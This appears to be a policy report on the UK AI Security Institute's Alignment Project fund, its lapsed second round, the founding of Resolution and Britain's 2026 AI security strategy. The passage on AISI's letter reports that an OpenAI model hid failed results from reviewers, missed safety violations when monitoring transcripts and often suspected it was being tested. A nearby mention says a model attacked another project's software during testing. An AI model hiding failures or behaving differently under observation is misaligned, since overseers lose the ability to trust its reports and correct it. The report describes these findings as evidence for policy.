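That defence has become weaker as AI takes on more of the research. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation, with AI agents attempting proofs and running experiments under human direction. It has to pay for every token, the small unit of text in which AI companies meter their models' work, and it initially sought to raise $100 million to $150 million. If the approach succeeds, it wants at least ten times as much. Although an organisation asking for donations has an interest in describing the need as large, some of the people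 who had run the Alignment Project evidently thought that a single research organisation needed several times the project's entire budget.

Resolution acknowledges that spending on alignment is held back partly by a shortage of experienced researchers who can help found new teams. This is consistent with AISI having more promising proposals in late 2025 than it could fund, because an academic who can carry out a well-defined project for £450,000 may not be able, or want, to build an organisation. After the February money had closed most of the gap, the fund was about the right size for the proposals it received in its first round, but it was much too small to keep independent research level with the companies as their spending grew.

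### The second round

In the February release, the government said a second round would open in summer 2026. In mid-March, UK AISI still said on the project's website that applications were "expected to reopen in summer 2026", and offered to email researchers updates.

By mid-August the notice on the UK government page for the fund had changed to say that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run further academic grant programmes. The notice gave no reason, and it did not rule out a round in 2027 or describe the project as finished. The page still said that the funders might consider larger grants in future.

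According to the same page, the whole £27 million was awarded in the first round, so a second would have needed new money. OpenAI had committed its grant only to the first round, and none of the February announcements set money aside for another. AISI could have tried to pay for it alone, but a round of the same size would have taken about two-fifths of the £66 million a year that it lists as its funding. The promised summer round therefore depended on existing backers giving again or new ones joining. There is no public record of whether AISI asked them or how they answered.

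Between March and August, Irving and some of the alignment team also left, and the prime minister broke up AISI's parent department. AISI also had 60 new projects to supervise. Any of these changes might have made another competition harder to run, but AISI did not mention them in its notice, and Resolution did not connect the departures with the missing round in its launch post. The timing alone is weak evidence that they prevented another round, especially since the lack of money is enough to explain it.

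The August notice sent researchers to AISI's general grants page for updates. At the end of May, the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page had listed two other schemes:

- The Challenge Fund offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on AI safety and security, including cyber-attacks, misuse and stronger protections for AI systems.
- The Systemic Safety Grants, for making society more resilient to AI risks, had closed to applications after selecting 20 projects.

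Neither was a substitute for the Alignment Project. The Challenge Fund's largest grant was less than half the Alignment Project's average, and it was open to universities and non-profits but not to companies. The page describing the Challenge Fund was also out of date. It still invited researchers to a June 2025 webinar, so it doesn't prove that the scheme was taking applications a year later.

The phrase "academic grant programs" leaves some doubt about who could apply to a successor. If AISI meant it literally, a non-profit such as LawZero might not qualify, although it received one of the most prominent grants in the first round. AISI may have been using "academic" loosely to mean research.

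The projects the fund had already chosen continued after the second round failed to open on time. A two-year grant that began in early 2026 would run until early 2028. But researchers who had new ideas, or who had narrowly missed out in 2025, had no second competition to enter that summer. The missing round also weakens the argument that the February pledges started a lasting programme, because they paid for a larger first round and nobody had secured the next one.

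### Irving's departure and the founding of Resolution

In May 2026, Irving announced in *Reflections on AISI* a decision to leave AISI and move back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. Irving described AISI as a favourite job, thought the friction of working inside government had in many ways eased, and encouraged experienced researchers to apply for the vacancy. Irving also planned to stay on as an adviser.

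Irving's planned non-profit launched in June as Sequent and was soon renamed Resolution. It brought together people from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI with Irving, and Resolution wrote that more of the team would follow. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to lead research at Timaeus. The founders planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, many in Berkeley and others working remotely from places including London and Melbourne.

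The founders think that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, may arrive within a few years, and that it is "unclear whether alignment is on track to be ready" by then. They headed their launch post more bluntly, "Alignment is not on track". They consider the companies' safety methods mostly reactive. Developers fix faults as they find them, which often works but gives little idea of when it will stop working. Resolution wants a principled reason to believe that a model that behaves well in tests will also do so over long tasks in the real world.

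One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training procedure makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare if training runs long enough and uses enough data. Researchers have such proofs for some simpler learning methods but not for neural networks. Resolution therefore hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, then make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible.

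The founders wanted several kinds of specialist in one organisation because problems such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer, draw on more than one field. Game theory might show that the debaters settle into a safe pattern of behaviour (an equilibrium), but that is useful only if training gets them there in practice, which is a question for learning theory. The founders argue that separate groups which exchange ideas every six months will have time for only a few exchanges before superintelligence arrives. They also expect a large organisation to find it easier to raise money and to afford the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their best models.

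These are reasons for building a large non-profit rather than complaints about AISI. The founders did explain why they had not joined an AI company. Irving worried about the companies' narrow range of approaches. The founders also argued that if they found alignment to be very hard, they would be freer to say so from outside, and wrote that they "might need to yell".

They do not promise that their plan will work. None of their approaches is highly likely to succeed alone, and they are not confident that automated research will be ready in time, even if the AI systems are honestly trying to help. When research depends on judging which problem or definition matters, an AI system's mistakes can be very hard to notice.

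If superintelligence is only a few years away, a gap of a year or more between rounds is a large part of the time available. On a slower timetable, it would be sensible to wait and see what the first 60 projects produced before funding more, though AISI did not give that as its reason either.

### Whether the work continued elsewhere

Despite the missing round, the people and their aims arguably survived, with more money. Resolution's interests overlap heavily with the fund's. Its list of promising areas includes mechanism design, which was the subject of Bergemann and Morris's grant, and LawZero's Scientist AI design. Resolution reports that its grant was confirmed six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient Giving, whereas AISI had allowed 16 weeks from the launch of its fund to the last notification of applicants. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AISI, which was choosing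 among hundreds of proposals while Coefficient Giving was considering one team.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had welcomed the Alignment Project at its launch and also welcomed the new organisation. He argues in *Import AI 461* that better alignment methods are needed before AI systems start building large parts of their successors, and that groups like Sequent improve the chances of getting them. He also values these groups' freedom to raise the alarm if a leading laboratory does something dangerous. His support for their independence is notable because Anthropic is one of those laboratories, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to funding such groups.

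The reply is convincing as a defence of alignment research in general, since Resolution's base grant alone is much bigger than the second round was likely to be. It is weaker as a defence of the fund, because the Alignment Project held an open competition for researchers in many fields, some far from AI, whereas Resolution mainly hires people to work in its own teams. Resolution has a budget for grants to other researchers, but describes it as small, and some of that money is for the field's shared infrastructure.

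Resolution could even make things harder for some of the people the fund might have helped. It doesn't currently plan to take on researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and its founders admit that recruiting experienced people who might have mentored them could reduce opportunities for newcomers. They call this unwelcome and say they are looking for ways to create posts in the wider field similar to postdoctoral ones, which an open grant round could have funded.

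Britain also lost some of the expertise it had built, as several leading members of AISI's alignment team had left by August. The fund's home page still offered grant holders support from that team then, including an expert researcher to discuss ideas with. Irving's advisory role and Resolution's London staff may preserve some of the connection, and British researchers should be able to use most of Resolution's results, since it intends to publish its work openly by default. But the government no longer employs the people doing the research and has no say in what Resolution studies.

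The move also changes the problem of company money. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, so the organisation doesn't depend on the developers it may need to criticise, although relying on one donor has its own risks. This may change, because Resolution wants to raise larger sums from a mixture of sources and expects a great deal of new philanthropic money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Much of these donors' wealth would depend on how well OpenAI and Anthropic did, although the companies themselves would not be the donors.

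## The announcement's place in UK AI security strategy

When ministers announced the new backers in February 2026, Britain had no law aimed at the companies that build frontier AI. The government tested these companies' models with their consent, paid for research, took part in international summits and encouraged firms and public services to use more AI. A research fund suited this approach because AISI could set one up without asking Parliament for new powers or developers for any changes.

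Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, warned in March 2025 that ministers might be delaying a bill on AI safety testing to stay close to the Trump administration (Jackson, *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, 2025). A year later, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes complained that the government had still published neither a draft bill nor a consultation (Holmes, *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, 2026). *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) explains that existing laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, did apply to AI.

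Most of the strategy dealt with models that companies had already built. AISI measured what the models could do and how well their safeguards worked, while other parts of government promoted their use. The Alignment Project, like ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, aimed to give developers better methods for building models. The fund also had diplomatic value. Backed by Canadian and Australian public bodies and four American technology companies, it gave Lammy and Narayan a British initiative to announce at a summit whose declaration was non-binding.

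Ministers kept pairing security with growth that spring. In an April speech at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, credited the institute with having long argued that technology is a defining feature of national security (*Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall, 2026). At London Tech Week in June, she counted AISI and a "pragmatic, not dogmatic" approach to regulation among Britain's advantages (*Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week*).

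### A new prime minister

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and brought AI closer to the centre of government. He moved AISI to the Cabinet Office and gave Narayan, who stayed on as AI minister, a seat at the cabinet table. In September Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency, according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). In the same speech he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States and a push for global rules through the G20, the group of large economies. President Trump rejects such rules, according to Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026).

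Narayan's language also changed. In February the minister had presented alignment research as a remedy for low public trust. On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and of building machines that leave human beings in charge. Narayan still wanted machines that make businesses more productive, but now described public safety as the "non-negotiable priority".

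That afternoon AISI published its first view of the technical practices that developers most urgently needed. It wrote that progress had outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, and that risks were appearing earlier, while companies were developing a model. This is awkward for an institute best known for testing models shortly before release. By then a company may have used the model for months in its own research and on its own computers, and a test comes too late to prevent harm during that period.

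### The October package

The Chancellor, John Healey, announced a package of AI spending on 24 October, four days before the Budget. Governments were under pressure to regulate after incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The measures on security, set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), were:

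- an additional £120 million for AISI
- £165 million for defence against biological threats, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure and the wider economy
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve the country's cyber defences

These come to £415 million. The total the Alignment Project had raised from all its backers equals about 6.5% of that. Stan (2026) reports in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the whole package was worth more than £600 million because it also covered chip design, British AI companies and other projects. Burnham's office later gave a total of £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but did not break it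 down, so we can't match it to the October list.

AISI's extra £120 million is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project and nearly twice the institute's yearly funding, though the Treasury did not say how many years it must cover. The Treasury said the money was for testing, research and technical standards. Some of it could reach outside researchers through AISI's grants, but the Treasury did not mention them. The government found the money a few months after AISI dropped its plans for a second round of the Alignment Project, and had not publicly set any of it aside for one.

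The companies contributed much more to the biosecurity lab than they had to the fund. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives separate figures for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | Alignment Project, February 2026 | AI Biosecurity Lab, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) | £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models |
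| Anthropic | A backer since 2025, amount undisclosed | Up to £100 million in model credits, plus model access and technical support |
| Microsoft | Amount and form undisclosed | Not among the announced partners |
| Total backing | Over £27 million | Up to £300 million, including £100 million from the government |
| Purpose | Outside research on alignment | Earlier detection of biological threats, and faster development of vaccines and treatments |

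On paper, OpenAI's October contribution is about 18 times its February grant, but it consists of model credits rather than cash. A university can spend cash on a mathematician's salary, equipment or a rival's models, while credits only cover use of the supplier's own models. Credits may also cost the supplier less than their stated value if they are counted at the prices customers pay. The government didn't explain how the credits were valued or how long the lab would have to use them.

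The purposes also differ. The lab will use frontier AI for useful work in biology, which can promote a company's product and give its staff experience with new customers. Alignment researchers may find that the product has a flaw nobody knows how to fix. In October the companies gave far more for the use of their models than OpenAI had given in February for research into whether such models can be made reliable. The credits may still benefit Britain, since detecting an epidemic earlier could save many lives. But they are poor evidence that the companies' support for independent alignment research was growing, and they add to the conflicts of interest at an institute that tests both companies' models for the same government.

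In the October announcement, the government published what each company would give and in what form, which it had not done for Microsoft in February. It can evidently obtain and publish such details when it and the companies want to.

### AISI's letter

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent a four-page warning to Burnham, who asked them to publish it the next day. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) says, in terms close to the definition of alignment, that there is no known way to ensure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend" (quoted in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). It adds that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s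 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The directors worried most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They wrote that this had come "a lot closer in recent months" and cited figures from two of the Alignment Project's backers. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, the month of the New Delhi announcement. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

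The directors warned that if AI systems do more of the research, development could accelerate "at the same time as the ability to monitor those systems weakens". There could be less time to assess each new model, and people would see less of how the work is done. The directors said they "remain highly uncertain", but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

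AISI had measured a similar acceleration in cybersecurity. According to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the length of the tasks that AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it was doubling in under five. That change raises annual growth from almost threefold to more than fivefold. The strongest models released since then were improving faster still.

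One possible answer is to have AI systems monitor each other, since people can't read everything that thousands of agents do. AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gives reason for caution. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts itself, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them. That rose to 51% when it could also see the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), perhaps because the written reasoning made bad conduct look justified. In 85% of runs, the model suspected it was being examined, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

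These results are unwelcome for OpenAI, and its grant to the fund evidently did not keep them private. They also show how little the strategy had solved by the end of the year. AISI had become very good at finding alignment failures, but its own directors told the prime minister that nobody knew how to prevent them.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham responded on 30 November at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of Commons committees question the prime minister. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wanted its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

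- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about what they know of the risks and quick to report incidents to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI.

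The guardrail about AI doing what people want describes what the Alignment Project funds. It requires that systems behave as intended and that people can intervene when they don't, which is close to the two research questions AISI set when it opened the fund. The hope for public confidence continues the argument ministers made in New Delhi. But in February the government had promised AI "under control" without specifying whose control, while Burnham said that humans must always keep control and that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the technology's future.

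In November the government wanted developers to disclose risks, report incidents and let outsiders check their work, which were new demands, as in February it had thanked companies for their money and publicly asked them for nothing else. The emphasis of its argument had also changed. Narayan had begun by arguing that distrust was holding back benefits for hospitals and jobs, whereas Burnham centred his case on a "dangerous tipping point", although he told MPs that it was not "all doom".

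Burnham had reason to do so, because a cyber-attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Such attacks are mostly a problem of misuse, but Burnham moved easily between misuse and loss of control when making the case.

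Governments can agree in the compact that AI must do what people want, but AISI's directors had just told Burnham in the letter that no known method ensures this. The G20 could honestly promise to fund the missing research, or to limit systems that nobody can show to be safe. When Burnham's office announced the compact, it did not mention the Alignment Project or any other funding for independent alignment research, though the requirement that AI do what people want was the guardrail that most needed such funding.

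### Research and cooperation, or binding duties

The guardrails on disclosure and independent checks raise a different problem because they don't need a scientific breakthrough. A developer can already report an incident if it chooses to, and the disagreement is about whether the law should require it.

Narayan argued in October that laws alone achieve little, citing the Industrial Revolution. Parliament passed laws to protect children in factories but, in Narayan's account, the state could not enforce them until it created an inspectorate in 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but emphasised building institutions with the expertise to understand AI. The history is a good argument for funding AISI but a weaker one for delaying legislation, because the factory inspectors had an Act of Parliament to enforce and AISI,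 despite its expertise, does not.

AISI preferred to work with the industry. It wrote in its October paper that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" but wanted to help develop good practice, which could later inform formal standards. This is sensible where the science is unsettled. If Parliament had fixed the details of safety testing in early 2025, the law might have focused on the weeks before a model's release and missed some of the risks that AISI now finds during development. Companies may also be more open with scientists who can't fine them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should not become a regulator because that would threaten its standing as a trusted and independent technical body.

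The Tony Blair Institute nevertheless proposed a narrow bill on frontier AI safety. Expert authorities would set technical details such as thresholds and test methods, so that these could change with the technology. That answers much of the worry about writing immature science into law, and it would let AISI remain an adviser while another body enforced the rules.

Two parliamentary committees wanted the government to go further. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI bill covering the whole supply chain and a single regulator with enforcement powers. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said that no country's current approach was "fit for purpose", according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Sobel mainly wanted people to know when AI is used in decisions about them and to be able to seek redress.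 Such rights matter whether or not a system is aligned, because an employer could tell a model to screen out certain applicants, and following that instruction would violate their rights.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, came closer to the subject of the Alignment Project. It praised AISI's work but identified ten gaps in the framework around it. Several of the gaps correspond to the guardrails Burnham announced 12 days later.

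| Burnham's guardrail | Position in February 2026 | Related gaps the committee found |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can step in | Research through the Alignment Project and AISI | Weak controls on training and on use inside companies; no power to halt deployment |
| Developers disclose risks and report incidents | Left to each company | No mandatory incident reporting; too little protection for whistleblowers |
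| Independent experts can check | AISI tests by agreement | No legal power to obtain access to models; no independent verification of safety claims |
| The public can be confident in AI | Ministers' main argument for the fund | No definition of acceptable harms; inadequate liability and redress |

The committee also agreed with the ministers' February argument that AI would not spread through the economy unless people trusted it, and said that recent incidents had damaged that trust. Narayan had concluded from this argument that Britain should fund research, but the committee concluded that the country needed enforceable rules, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

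Others made the case in and around Parliament. In the Lords on 4 June, Holmes asked the government for its assessment of a bill covering all sectors (Hansard, 2026). According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham in September to back Sobel's proposal to ban superintelligence, and the government answered that this was not the right approach.

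Burnham concentrated on international principles. When he proposed the compact, the Prime Minister's Office urged countries to agree quickly on the guardrails but did not mention a British bill on frontier AI. One practical reason to start with other countries is that Britain might otherwise have to rewrite its own rules to fit an agreement, and developers would face one more national system in the meantime. But G20 leaders will not hold their summit until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. The business committee wanted domestic measures soon, and also asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention in 2027.

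The government was willing to legislate on related risks. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious cyber-attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours, increase fines for organisations that cut corners, and extend regulation to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. A company running a hospital's computers could therefore face a legal deadline for reporting an attack, but no British law on frontier AI would impose an equivalent duty on a developer whose model attacked a stranger's software project during a test. Ministers can argue that cyber-attacks are better understood than misaligned models. That is a reason to be careful about what developers must prevent, but it does little to justify exempting them from reporting incidents that have already happened.

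### The pledges as evidence

Supporters of voluntary cooperation can fairly cite the February announcement as evidence for their view. No law required OpenAI or Microsoft to support the Alignment Project, and they pledged their support when AISI was short of money for it. A compulsory levy on developers might have raised more, but it would have needed legislation.

The pledges did not require either company to delay a product, open a model to inspection or adopt anything the researchers discovered. The business committee warned that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the public authorities disagree about safety. A donation to outside researchers is almost no evidence of how a company would behave in those situations, where cooperating might mean losing a launch and hundreds of millions of pounds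 in sales.

The pledges give limited and mixed evidence about voluntary disclosure. OpenAI published its amount and terms, while Microsoft published neither, and nobody required it to. Companies usually like to publicise their gifts and have reasons to keep quiet about their failures, so it's hard to be confident that a system that left the details of Microsoft's gift unpublished would reveal every serious incident. Anthropic's public account of Claude's unintended actions on real websites is a better argument for the voluntary approach, because the company published it even though it was embarrassing. But it shows only what one developer chose to do, and a reporting law would be aimed at developers that choose not to disclose.

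### What Britain can do without the United States and China

The best argument against relying on a British law is that most of the companies it would need to regulate are abroad. The business committee conceded that firms based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Narayan said that such models make it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island".

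A British law could still set conditions for companies that want to sell to British customers or supply public services. It could also give AISI a right to test models before they go on sale in Britain. Its effect would depend on whether developers chose to comply or to keep their newest models out of a medium-sized market. A company that withheld a model could still train it, because Britain can't order a laboratory in California or Hangzhou to stop a training run.

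The compact has the same limit, because an agreement without the US and China would leave out the two governments with direct power over most frontier developers. It could not by itself slow the self-improvement that worried AISI's directors. Other G20 members could still adopt common tests and share what they learn, and Burnham's offer of AISI's expertise would help governments that have no comparable institute. If enough of them asked for the same evidence before buying a model, developers might find it easier to provide it everywhere.

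Research is less exposed to this problem. A mathematician with a British grant can publish a better way to train or monitor a model, and a company in either country can use it without its government signing anything. This was one advantage of the Alignment Project, though it still depends on developers wanting to use the findings. AISI was due to publish its proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, on 14 and 15 December in Miami.
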